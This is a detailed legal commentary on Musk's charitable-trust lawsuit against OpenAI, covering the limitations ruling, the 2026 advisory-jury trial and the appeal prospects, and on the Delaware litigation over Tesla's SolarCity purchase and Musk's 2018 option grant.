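The claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties required proof of actual knowledge, not just vague suspicion. Microsoft pointed to contracts in which OpenAI had promised that their deals would not break an obligation to anyone else. The judge thought other evidence could outweigh those contracts. Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans. Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives included the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI. They also recorded Satya Nadella, the chief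 executive, saying that Musk's view of a "closed" OpenAI needed thinking through. The notes show that Microsoft saw a possible problem with Musk, but not that anyone there knew he had set binding terms.

### Whether Musk sued in time

California gives a plaintiff three years to sue for fraud and two for unjust enrichment of the kind Musk alleged. Under the state's discovery rule, the period starts only when the plaintiff learns, or should have learned, of the wrong. Musk filed his federal case in August 2024, so his fraud claim was too late if he should have discovered the wrong before August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was too late if he should have discovered it before August 2022.

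| Date | What Musk knew or could have known |
|---|---|
| 2017 | He suspected that he was being "swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm |
| March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | He wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
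| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |

Musk said he learned the true extent of the change only in 2023. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed little. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", but apparently did not mention the size of the profit cap or of the charity's transfers.

The judge left the question to the jury because both sides had evidence and courts rarely decide the date by which someone should have discovered a fraud without a trial. OpenAI had the stronger evidence, since five of the six events in the table came before August 2021. Musk's only answer was that what he knew by then was too incomplete to reveal a breach. The judge did not rule on whether the charitable trust claim was also too late, because OpenAI had not argued that in this motion. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk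 had waited too long to bring that claim as well, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

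## The trial of Musk v. OpenAI and its appeal, 2026

Musk took fewer claims to trial than Gonzalez Rogers had allowed in January. On April 24, 2026, three days before jury selection, she granted his request to drop the fraud claims. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that this left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The jury would also consider a claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, which could succeed only if there had been a breach.

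Musk no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman lied to him in 2017, but he still had to prove that his gifts had created a trust, that the defendants had breached it, and that he had sued in time.

### What Musk asked for

In January, Musk had asked for money for himself. His damages expert, Paul Wazzan, estimated how much the OpenAI nonprofit had gained from Musk's contributions by multiplying three numbers:

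*value of the business × nonprofit's share of the business × part of the nonprofit's value due to Musk*

For example, if the business is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit owns 26% of it, and half of the nonprofit's value is due to Musk, the gain is $65 billion. Wazzan's highest total, including Microsoft's gains, was about $134 billion.

The third number, the share of the gain credited to Musk, is the hardest to defend. Musk gave about $38 million of the roughly $133 million in donations that OpenAI reported from 2016 to 2020, or 29%. At 29%, the gain in the example falls to about $37 billion. A higher percentage would have to count his reputation, advice and help with recruiting, which have no market price. Even 29% assumes that the first donors deserve all the credit for what the nonprofit owns, and the later staff and investors none.

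Under the January plan, the charity would have paid Musk. On April 7 he reversed this and asked that all wrongful gains go to the charity. He also asked the judge to:

- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman from their executive posts;
- undo the October 2025 recapitalisation;
- order OpenAI to keep its original charter commitments, under the court's continuing supervision.

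OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush" in a court filing three days later. It argued that a claim for money on the charity's behalf was derivative, and that the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring derivative claims. It also cited a California statute that lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. Musk had not tried to block the final version of the recapitalisation before it closed, and his own nonprofit expert had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings.

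Wazzan's method was also poorly suited to the new request. He had testified that all the gains he calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, and that he had not analysed the gains of any other OpenAI defendant. Returning those gains to the charity would mean paying it with its own money. Musk needed separate figures for Altman, Brockman and others who had profited. Even if Musk had won the first phase of the trial, he might have recovered far less than $134 billion.

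### Evidence of a promise and a breach

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, and the jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Musk's lawyers relied on messages from 2015 to show what he had been promised. That year Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

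These messages show that the purpose mattered to Musk and that Altman knew it, but neither man wrote that the gifts depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued that the money came without conditions. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive document had emerged.

The judge's instructions made Musk's task harder by narrowing her example of a gift specific enough to create a trust. In January the example was a gift to a hospital for medical research in general, but it was now a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease". Musk said he had given money to develop AI safely, as open source and for the benefit of humanity, purposes that covered most of what OpenAI did.

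To prove a breach, Musk's lawyers argued that the nonprofit became a "shell" after 2019, when its staff and intellectual property moved to the for-profit company. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling its Picassos. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. He had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out, according to Daily Journal. Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion developer Helion Energy, which later made large deals with OpenAI.

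OpenAI's main reply was that its nonprofit held a stake in the business worth about $200 billion, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. This is a good answer to the charge that Altman and Brockman had stripped the charity of its assets, but it is not a complete defence to breach of trust. If Musk's gifts required a nonprofit to do open-source research, then under *Holt* the charity's later wealth would not excuse a change of purpose, though it might affect the remedy.

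Both sides also used the 2017 negotiations, in which Musk had sought control of a for-profit OpenAI. His proposal made it less likely that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI never become a business, and it showed that he knew early on what his co-founders were considering. But a donor can accept a for-profit arm that raises money for a charity and still object when the business displaces the charity. Musk said this was his position, and jurors had to decide whether to believe him.

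Microsoft argued that it had no part in creating the for-profit company. Its lawyers said Microsoft had investigated OpenAI carefully before investing and found no sign that Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

### Whether Musk had sued in time

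The first questions for the jury concerned the statute of limitations. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) set out the judge's instructions, which produced a different cut-off date for each claim:

| Claim | Date Musk sued | Time allowed | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 5, 2024 | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
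| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | August 5, 2024 | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding a breach of trust, against Microsoft | November 14, 2024 | Three years | November 14, 2021 |

Musk had sued too late if he knew, or should have known, before the cut-off date that he had a claim. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that the limitations period begins once a plaintiff suspects, or has reason to suspect, that someone has wronged him. He does not need to know every detail by then, because he can use the lawsuit to discover the rest.

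The limitations period cannot start before there is a wrong to discover, so Musk's suspicion in 2017 that he was being "swindled" did not by itself show that he had sued too late. OpenAI had not yet created its for-profit arm. The defendants therefore had to rely on later events. OpenAI emphasised that his direct gifts had stopped in 2017, that it had spent the money years before he sued, and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019 after sending him the plans.

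Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly cited Musk's public complaint in September 2020 that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Musk wrote this more than a year before the cut-off date for the claim against Microsoft. It was strong evidence because it showed what Musk thought at the time, not just what he could have learned from an email or a news report.

Musk answered that the first two Microsoft deals, in 2019 and 2021, had not troubled him, and that the breach came with the $10 billion deal in 2023, which Molo called a "horse of a different color". According to Daily Journal, Musk argued that this deal removed the caps on investors' profits. The deal did cap Microsoft's return, but it let the cap rise every year. This was a real change, but it added to an arrangement that Musk already knew about.

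Musk's account of the promise made it harder for him to argue that he had sued in time. By 2020, OpenAI had moved its staff into a for-profit company and licensed a model exclusively to Microsoft, which arguably broke any promise to remain a nonprofit and publish its technology openly. To avoid missing the deadline for suing, Musk had to say that those steps were acceptable, which made the promise look looser than the one he was asking the court to enforce.

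The defendants had a milder version of the same problem, because they argued that Musk should have recognised a wrong years earlier while denying that they had done anything wrong. The law allows this because a limitations defence depends on when the plaintiff could have brought his claim, whether or not it had merit.

Musk would probably have lost the case even if he had not withdrawn his first lawsuit from state court in 2024. If the judge had counted from that filing, the cut-off for the trust claim would have been about five months earlier, at the end of February 2021. The creation of the for-profit company and his "captured" post would both still have come before that date.

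### The advisory jury's verdict

In federal court, the right to a jury generally covers claims for money that the old English law courts would have heard, but not claims about trusts or requests for orders to change how an organisation is run. A judge may still ask an advisory jury for its opinion and then decide the facts herself. Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on April 16 to use an advisory jury. They also agreed to split the trial, with the jury advising on liability and the judge alone hearing evidence on remedies.

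The verdict form had eight questions, with those on timing first, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18. While they deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers began the remedies phase, with Wazzan as the first witness. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a court official handed her a note at 10:23 saying the jury had finished. The jurors had unanimously found that Musk sued too late.

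The judge adopted the jury's findings as her own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" because "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict. She promised a brief written ruling.

Because timing decided the case, neither the jury nor the judge resolved several important disputes:

- **Whether there was a trust.** They did not decide whether Musk's gifts were for a specific purpose or for OpenAI's general work.
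- **Whether anyone broke it.** They made no finding on whether the for-profit company, the 2023 Microsoft deal or the founders' personal gains violated the terms of his gifts.
- **Whether anyone was unjustly enriched.** Brockman's stake and Altman's outside investments remained unexamined as legal wrongs.
- **Whether Microsoft knowingly helped.** This depended on the first two questions.
- **Whether Musk had "unclean hands".** This defence can defeat a plaintiff who has himself acted wrongly in the same matter. OpenAI based it on his attempts to hire its employees for a rival AI business.

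OpenAI therefore won the case without a ruling that it had kept its promises. Molo called the defence "technical", while William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one", arguing that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt's explanation went further than the verdict, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late but did not have to decide why.

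### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the result a "calendar technicality". Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be hard to win because the timing question was factual (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error.

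The advisory jury makes the appeal slightly less predictable. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's findings, not the jury's. Federal rules require her to state those findings, and if they are too thin to review, the appeals court could send the case back for fuller ones, which would delay the result but might not change it. Musk would have difficulty arguing that he was denied a binding jury, because he agreed to an advisory one.

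Musk might do better to argue that the judge should have treated the 2023 deal as a separate wrong with its own deadline for suing. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed a customer to sue over recent overcharges even though he had discovered the first ones too long ago to sue over them. That case concerned repeated bills, and a court might not extend it to a charity's restructuring. Musk would also normally have to show that his lawyers had made this argument at trial.

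An appeal carries a risk for donors in general, because OpenAI can defend its victory on any ground the record supports, including its argument that Musk never had standing. If the Ninth Circuit accepted that argument, its decision would replace the January ruling in Musk's favour with a binding precedent against donors.

The verdict also left unresolved the antitrust claims that Gonzalez Rogers had postponed in 2025. On July 1, 2026, she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate those and other remaining claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Soon afterwards Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, noted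 the judge's scepticism. She had remarked after the trial that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry.

In August 2025 the judge let OpenAI pursue counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition over his publicity about his bid for the charity's assets, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025).

The remaining claims can affect the timing of the appeal, because a party in federal court can ordinarily appeal only after the judge has resolved every claim, unless she enters a separate final judgment on some of them. In early December 2026, it was unclear whether the mediation had produced a settlement or whether the Ninth Circuit had begun to consider the charity claims.

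### Does the result make it easier to loot charities?

Molo told jurors in his opening statement that a verdict for OpenAI would let anyone take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026). After losing, Musk said the result would create "a precedent to loot charities". A trial court's decision sets no binding precedent, but it could encourage a charity's managers to think they are safe if no one sues within three years.

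The discovery rule protects donors when misuse of a charity's assets is hidden from them, but it did not help Musk, because OpenAI had told him about the for-profit company and he had publicly complained about Microsoft.

A gradual change is more dangerous. Suppose a charity openly moves its staff into a company whose investors' profits are capped. A donor thinks this is a reasonable way to raise money and doesn't sue. Four years later, the company loosens the caps and its managers receive billions of dollars in shares. If a court treats all of this as one wrong that began with the move, the donor has lost his claim by waiting. If he sues at the first step, he may lose because little harm has been done yet. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a serious later change as a new breach.

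The attorney general has more time to sue than Musk had, because California's Government Code generally allows him ten years to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property. If a claim over OpenAI's for-profit company arose in March 2019, he would have until March 2029 to bring it, and longer for a claim over the 2023 deal. Musk's delay does not count against the state, which represents the public rather than a single donor.

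That reply to Musk is strong in law but weaker in practice. Bonta refused Musk permission to sue on the public's behalf, then negotiated a settlement that accepted OpenAI's new structure. An attorney general may have good reasons for such choices, but a donor who disagrees has little recourse once the deadline for his own claims has passed.

Because Musk was a competitor, OpenAI had another reason to object to his delay. He complained in 2020, founded xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024. By then OpenAI led the industry and investors had committed billions of dollars. Filing deadlines exist partly to stop plaintiffs from waiting to see whether a venture succeeds before suing. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit AI company while objecting to OpenAI's.

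A rival's accusations can be true whatever his motives, and few disinterested donors could afford a case like this one. Musk's lawsuit made public Brockman's journal and sworn testimony from OpenAI's leaders, which EyesOnOpenAI then cited when it asked Bonta to reopen the settlement. A court can guard against a self-interested plaintiff by sending any recovery to the charity, as Musk eventually proposed. The filing deadline is a cruder safeguard, because it would also have barred a donor with no competing business who had known the same facts and waited just as long.

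## Delaware's review of Musk's dealings with Tesla, 2016 to 2025

Tesla's shareholders have accused Musk of enriching himself at the company's expense, much as he accused others in the OpenAI case of enriching themselves at a charity's. They took him to trial twice in Delaware, first over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity and then over the stock options its board granted him in 2018. He won the first case because Tesla had paid a fair price. He lost the second at trial, but the state's Supreme Court restored his options because the justices thought cancelling them was the wrong remedy and the plaintiff had sought no other.

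Although neither dispute was about AI, shareholders rely on the same law when they accuse a founder of moving value between his companies, as Tesla shareholders did over xAI in 2024.

### Control without a majority of the votes

Entire fairness applies when a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest in a deal, or when most of the directors on the board that approved it do. Lawsuits against founders therefore usually begin with an argument about control. Before Delaware narrowed its definition of control in March 2025, a plaintiff could prove that a shareholder with less than 50% of the votes had control by showing that he held a large block of votes and had power over management or the deal in dispute. Judges also considered the shareholder's conduct, such as whether he threatened directors or dictated the timetable.

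Musk owned about 22% of Tesla's shares, which made it hard to decide whether he was a controlling shareholder. The SolarCity plaintiffs relied mainly on his position as chairman, chief executive and the person whose loss would hurt Tesla most. Slights, the judge in that case, cited a paper by Lawrence Hamermesh and colleagues, who argue that being valuable to a company does not make an executive its controlling shareholder. In their view, the law is strict with controllers because they can use their votes to remove directors or block other deals, and Musk's 22% was not enough to remove any director.

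The plaintiffs' view is also partly persuasive, because directors who believe the company would fail without its chief executive may defer to him as much as they would to a majority owner. But if that belief were enough to trigger the strictest review, courts would have to apply it to almost any admired founder's pay. Slights called the law on this point "in flux" and avoided the question. He took some comfort from law professor Ann Lipton's suggestion that uncertainty can be useful, because a board that cannot tell whether its founder has control has more reason to protect the other shareholders.

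### Fair process, fair price and the burden of proof

Under entire fairness, the defendants normally have to prove that the deal was fair in both process and price. Fair dealing covers who proposed the deal and when, how the two sides negotiated, and what the directors and shareholders knew when they approved it. Fair price covers the economics, including the assets, earnings, market value and prospects of whatever changed hands. The court asks whether the price fell within a range that a reasonable, well-informed buyer or seller might have accepted.

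The judge then reaches a single conclusion about process and price together. Price usually counts for more, because it is hard to argue that a founder drained value from a company that received fair value in return. Hard bargaining is also evidence that the price was fair. But directors can breach their duties through a grossly unfair process even when the price is fair, as the Court of Chancery found in a 2014 case about a company called Nine Systems.

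Defendants can improve their position by giving someone independent the power to refuse the deal. A special committee can hire its own advisers, bargain and walk away. A vote of the minority shareholders lets the people who would bear the loss reject the deal, but they cannot negotiate better terms. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), which arose when the financier Ronald Perelman's company bought out the other shareholders of a business it controlled, Delaware's Supreme Court rewarded defendants who used both. The rules before the 2025 legislation were:

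| Protection in a controlling shareholder's deal | Standard of review | Who has to persuade the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | Entire fairness | The defendants, that the deal was fair |
| An independent committee or an informed minority vote | Entire fairness | The plaintiff, that it was unfair |
| Both, promised before any bargaining over price | Business judgment rule | The plaintiff, who must overcome the presumption in the directors' favour |

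Moving from the first row to the second helps defendants only modestly, because the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The third row helps them much more, because a judge can often dismiss the case before the plaintiff sees internal documents.

*In re Match Group* (2024) made it harder for a deal to qualify for the third row. IAC, an internet company, had separated from Match, the dating-app business it controlled, and one of the three members of Match's committee had close ties to IAC. The Delaware Supreme Court held that every member of such a committee had to be independent. It also confirmed that a controlling shareholder needed both protections in any deal that gave him a special benefit, not only in a buyout of the minority.

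If there was no controlling shareholder, an informed vote of the disinterested shareholders was enough by itself to restore the business judgment rule. Tesla held a vote on SolarCity but formed no committee, so it mattered a great deal whether Musk's 22% stake made him a controller. If it did, he had to defend the deal on its merits. Otherwise, the plaintiffs would almost certainly lose, provided the vote was properly informed.

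### The purchase of SolarCity

SolarCity installed solar panels and let customers pay over 20 to 30 years, so it constantly needed to borrow. By late 2015 it was running short of cash. Its lenders could declare a default if its average monthly cash balance fell below about $116 million, which could have triggered defaults on its other debts.

Musk owned about 22% of both Tesla and SolarCity, so he would have gained little through his shares if Tesla overpaid for SolarCity. But he had other reasons to want SolarCity rescued. Two of his cousins had founded it, and SpaceX had bought $255 million of its bonds in the year to March 2016. His brother Kimbal, a Tesla director, had borrowed against his own SolarCity shares.

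Most of Tesla's other directors also had ties to SolarCity. Antonio Gracias sat on both boards. Brad Buss had been SolarCity's chief financial officer until that February. Steve Jurvetson's venture capital firm was one of SolarCity's largest institutional shareholders, and Ira Ehrenpreis's business partner was on its board. Robyn Denholm was the only one of the seven directors whom the plaintiffs accepted as having no conflict.

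Tesla paid entirely in its own shares, and the exchange ratio changed as its advisers learned about SolarCity's finances:

| Stage in 2016 | Tesla shares offered for each SolarCity share |
|---|---|
| First offer, June 20 | 0.122 to 0.131 |
| Reduced offer in late July, after Tesla's advisers found the cash shortage | 0.105 |
| Final offer, July 30 | 0.110 |

A holder of 1,000 SolarCity shares received 110 Tesla shares. Because the ratio was fixed, the value of the deal moved with Tesla's share price. It fell from $25.37 per SolarCity share, or $2.6 billion in total, when the companies signed to $20.35, or about $2.1 billion, when the deal closed in November. At the closing price, the top of Tesla's first offer range would have cost the company roughly $400 million more.

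Musk interfered with the process throughout. He told his cousin Lyndon Rive, who ran SolarCity, that Tesla would buy the company and lend it money in the meantime, although Tesla's board had approved neither. Before he first proposed a deal to the board, he had Tesla's finance chief analyse one without telling the directors. He helped choose Tesla's lawyers, spoke often with Evercore, the bank advising Tesla, and published a plan for combining the companies while the board was still negotiating. He and Gracias did not vote on the deal, but Kimbal did. Nobody at trial could explain why the board had not formed a committee.

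Yet the board also refused Musk several times. It turned down the purchase in February and March because Tesla was struggling to build its Model X, and it never made the loan he had promised. Denholm led the negotiations with Evercore's help, and they used what they learned to push the price below the first offer. About 85% of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders favoured the deal. Slights gave the vote less weight than he might have, because the plaintiffs had challenged what Tesla told shareholders and many of the institutions that voted probably owned SolarCity shares too.

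At trial, the plaintiffs argued that SolarCity was insolvent and worth nothing. This was risky because any good evidence of substantial value would count against it. SolarCity had more than 30% of the American home solar market and estimated that its contracts would bring in $2.2 billion after it repaid the related debt. Financial institutions had joined in more than $3 billion of its financing between late 2015 and the end of 2016. The final price was within or below all seven valuation ranges Evercore had given the board. By the trial, Tesla had collected about $1 billion from SolarCity's old contracts and expected at least $2 billion more.

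The evidence that Tesla gained from combining the businesses was weaker. Tesla moved SolarCity's staff to work on the Model 3, closed the main sales channels and still depended on other companies to make and install parts of its solar products. But SolarCity's contracts had value even if the combination fell short of expectations, so a reasonable buyer could have agreed to the price.

Slights ruled for Musk in April 2022 but criticised him for not staying out of the negotiations. Slights wrote that Tesla should have formed a committee, even a "committee of one", and could probably have avoided the lawsuit by doing so. The other directors had already settled for $60 million, which their insurers paid.

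The plaintiffs sought more than $13 billion from Musk, according to Weinstein, Richter and Epstein (2023), in *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee*. That was several times what Tesla had paid for SolarCity, presumably because Tesla's shares had risen since. A share worth $185 at the closing had become five shares worth about $4,500 in total by the judgment.

Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the SolarCity ruling on June 6, 2023. Baker Botts' *Entire Fairness* notes that the justices expressed some dissatisfaction with Slights's decision but agreed that price was the most important consideration. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla’s Acquisition of SolarCity as “Entirely Fair”* points out that they also accepted that a board may have legitimate reasons for not using both a committee and a vote. A founder can therefore win without using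 a committee, but it took Musk more than six years and an 11-day trial.

### Why claims about dilution now belong to the company

The SolarCity plaintiffs brought their case partly as a class action, in which any damages would go to the shareholders themselves. They had to drop the class claims between the trial and the judgment because the law had changed.

Under the *Tooley* test, a claim that a company issued its shares too cheaply looks derivative, because the company received too little. In *Gentile v. Rossette* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court made an exception for controlling shareholders. The controller of a small software company forgave a debt in exchange for new shares at a tenth of the agreed price, which raised his stake from about 61% to more than 90%. The court reasoned that he had taken value and votes from the minority shareholders as well as from the company, so they could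 sue directly.

The exception mattered because the former shareholders would have had no case without a direct claim. That company had since merged into another, which generally ends the former shareholders' right to bring a derivative suit. The derivative claim stays with the company, and its new owner decides whether to pursue it.

The Supreme Court abandoned the exception on September 20, 2021, in *Brookfield v. Rosson*. Brookfield, an investment group, controlled the renewable-energy company TerraForm Power and had bought $650 million of new TerraForm shares at a price that other shareholders considered too low. They sued, and Brookfield bought them out while the case was pending. The justices held that a company that sells its shares too cheaply is the one harmed, even if the buyer controls it. They reasoned that the minority shareholders' losses follow from the company's loss, and that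 a payment to the company compensates for both. They also thought the exception had confused the lower courts.

This is sound as long as the minority still owns shares. Take again the company with 100 shares worth $10 each that sells 25 new ones at $2, so that each share falls to $8.40. This time the buyer is its founder, who already owns 40 shares, while the public owns the other 60. The company has lost $200, and the public's shares lose $96 in total. What the public can recover then depends on whether the founder buys it out:

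| | The public keeps its shares | The founder buys out the public at $8.40 a share before judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative claim: the founder pays the company $200 | Each share returns to $10, so the public regains $96 | The public gets nothing, and the founder owns the company that holds the claim |
| Direct claim: the founder pays the public | The public gets $96 | The public gets $96 |

A controlling shareholder who has diluted minority shareholders therefore has an extra reason to buy them out. Former shareholders can still sue directly over an unfair merger price, for example by arguing that the price left out the value of a pending claim. That argument requires them to persuade a judge that the claim was strong, that it was large compared with the merger, and that the buyer would not pursue it. A derivative suit may also survive if the only purpose of the merger was to end it.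 These routes are narrower than the one the court closed, and minority shareholders may have no remedy for a modest dilution followed by a very large merger.

Tesla remained a separate company after the SolarCity deal and its shareholders kept their shares, so the change did not end their case and affected only who would have received the money if Musk had lost.

### The 2018 options

The second case concerned Musk's pay. In January 2018, Tesla's board granted him options in twelve parts, or tranches, each covering 1% of Tesla's shares at the time. The options let him buy shares at $350.02, the last closing price before the board's decision, for up to ten years. For him to earn each tranche, Tesla had to reach the next market value milestone and also meet a target for revenue or adjusted profit. The first milestone was $100 billion, about twice what Tesla was then worth, and the rest followed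 at intervals of $50 billion up to $650 billion.

Tesla passed every milestone within five years, and by January 2023 Musk had earned all the options. After share splits, he had 303,960,630 options with an exercise price of $23.33 each. After subtracting the exercise price, they were worth about $54 billion with Tesla's shares at $200 and $114 billion at $400.

The board had made the grant conditional on approval by shareholders other than Musk and his brother, and 73% of the votes cast were in favour. Richard Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, sued in June 2018. The head of the Court of Chancery ruled for him after a five-day trial in *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024).

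She decided the question that Slights had avoided, writing that "Musk controlled Tesla", at least for this transaction. She cited his 21.9% stake, his roles as chairman and "Superstar CEO", his ties to the directors and, above all, his control of the process. Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known Musk for 15 years. Gracias had done business with him for more than 20 and regularly went on holiday with his family. Todd Maron, the Tesla general counsel who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

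The directors' own testimony was the most damaging evidence. Ehrenpreis said of Musk, "We were not on different sides of things." Musk had proposed the size and structure of the grant, and the only large change to his proposal was a reduction he made himself. The board and its pay committee held a total of ten meetings about the plan over nine months, but Musk changed the schedule or the terms just before six of them. The directors also avoided comparing the grant with pay at other companies, though it was about 250 times the median award at Tesla's peers.

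Because Musk had control, the defendants had to prove that the grant was fair. A properly informed shareholder vote would have shifted that burden to Tornetta, but McCormick found that shareholders were not properly informed because Tesla had described directors with close ties to Musk as independent and had left out important details of the process.

On price, the defence argued that shareholders had given up about 6% of Tesla in return for $600 billion of growth. McCormick saw the appeal of this argument but pointed out that Musk's existing shares gained more than $10 billion each time Tesla's value rose by $50 billion. Musk had no plans to leave, and nobody had asked whether Tesla needed to pay him so much to keep him.

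The defence could reply that an owner may work less hard for a company when he has several others to run, and Musk was dividing his time between Tesla and SpaceX. But the grant did not require him to spend any set amount of time at Tesla. The board had obtained higher targets but no commitment of Musk's time, which was its concern. This makes McCormick's criticism persuasive, but it does not show that a fair grant would have been zero.

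The two cases involved the same founder, nearly the same stake and several of the same directors. In the SolarCity deal, someone had bargained against Musk, and the judge could compare the price with market evidence. The directors said they had not bargained at all over Musk's 2018 pay package.

### The rescission and the second vote

McCormick cancelled the whole grant on January 30, 2024. This remedy, called rescission, returns both sides to where they were before the transaction. She thought it was practical because Musk had not yet used any of the options. She did not consider it harsh, since his existing shares had gained tens of billions of dollars in value. The defendants had also given her no way to work out how much of the grant would have been fair.

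Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the same grant again. A one-member special committee, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, recommended it after eight weeks' work. Tesla sent shareholders a full copy of McCormick's ruling and warned them that a new pay plan could bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. On June 13, 2024, a majority of the disinterested shares at the meeting voted in favour.

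McCormick refused to change her decision. She held that a party could not reverse the result of a trial by creating new facts after losing, and that the defendants had raised the argument too late. She added that a vote could not excuse a controlling shareholder's deal unless an independent committee had been in place from the start, and that Tesla's new explanation to shareholders was also misleading.

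The defendants had a reasonable complaint on the merits, since shareholders in 2024 had the judge's criticisms in front of them, knew far more than they had in 2018, and still wanted Musk to have the options. But Tesla had already received the growth the grant was meant to encourage, so shareholders were voting on whether to honour a bargain and keep Musk content, rather than on whether the bargain had been a good one. If a second vote could always overturn a defendant's loss in court, boards would have less reason to be candid with shareholders before the first.

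McCormick also awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million. This was 15% of the $2.3 billion at which she valued the cancelled options, based on their estimated worth when they were granted.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's grant in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), an unsigned opinion by all five justices dated December 19. The court ruled for Musk only on the ground that rescission was the wrong remedy. The defendants had offered two other grounds, that entire fairness should not have applied and that the second vote had ratified the grant.

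They gave three reasons. First, rescission has to return both sides to their earlier positions, and no court could give Musk back six years of work. Second, the gains on his existing shares could not count as pay for his work under the 2018 grant, because Tesla had not given him those shares in exchange for that work. Third, McCormick should not have expected the defendants to suggest a smaller remedy, because although they had to prove that the grant was fair, Tornetta had to prove that he was entitled to the remedy he wanted.

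Tornetta had asked the court, as an alternative, to reduce the grant to something in line with other chief executives' pay, but he dropped that request after the trial. With nothing else to award, the justices gave him $1 in nominal damages. The justices also cut his lawyers' fee to four times their normal hourly rates, a total that Tesla had put at about $54.5 million.

The lawyers nevertheless claimed a partial victory. In Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025), they announced that the court had "affirmed" McCormick's ruling that the directors breached their duties. Parts of the decision support them. The justices affirmed her judgment in part and did not overturn any of her findings on liability. Quoting an earlier case, they also described nominal damages as a way of declaring that a defendant has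 infringed the plaintiff's rights, so the $1 award suggests that the defendants did something wrong.

The justices wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination" and would therefore take the "narrower path" of deciding the remedy. They did not say whether McCormick was right about the breach, nor did they rule on whether Musk controlled Tesla, whether the grant was unfair, or whether the second vote could have cured it. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) also describes the opinion as leaving those questions unaddressed.

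The Delaware Supreme Court neither reversed nor endorsed McCormick's finding of a breach, so the finding still stands between these parties and is the basis for the $1 award. A later plaintiff can cite her opinion as a trial judge's reasoning, but not as a holding by Delaware's highest court that a chief executive with 22% of the votes controls his company.

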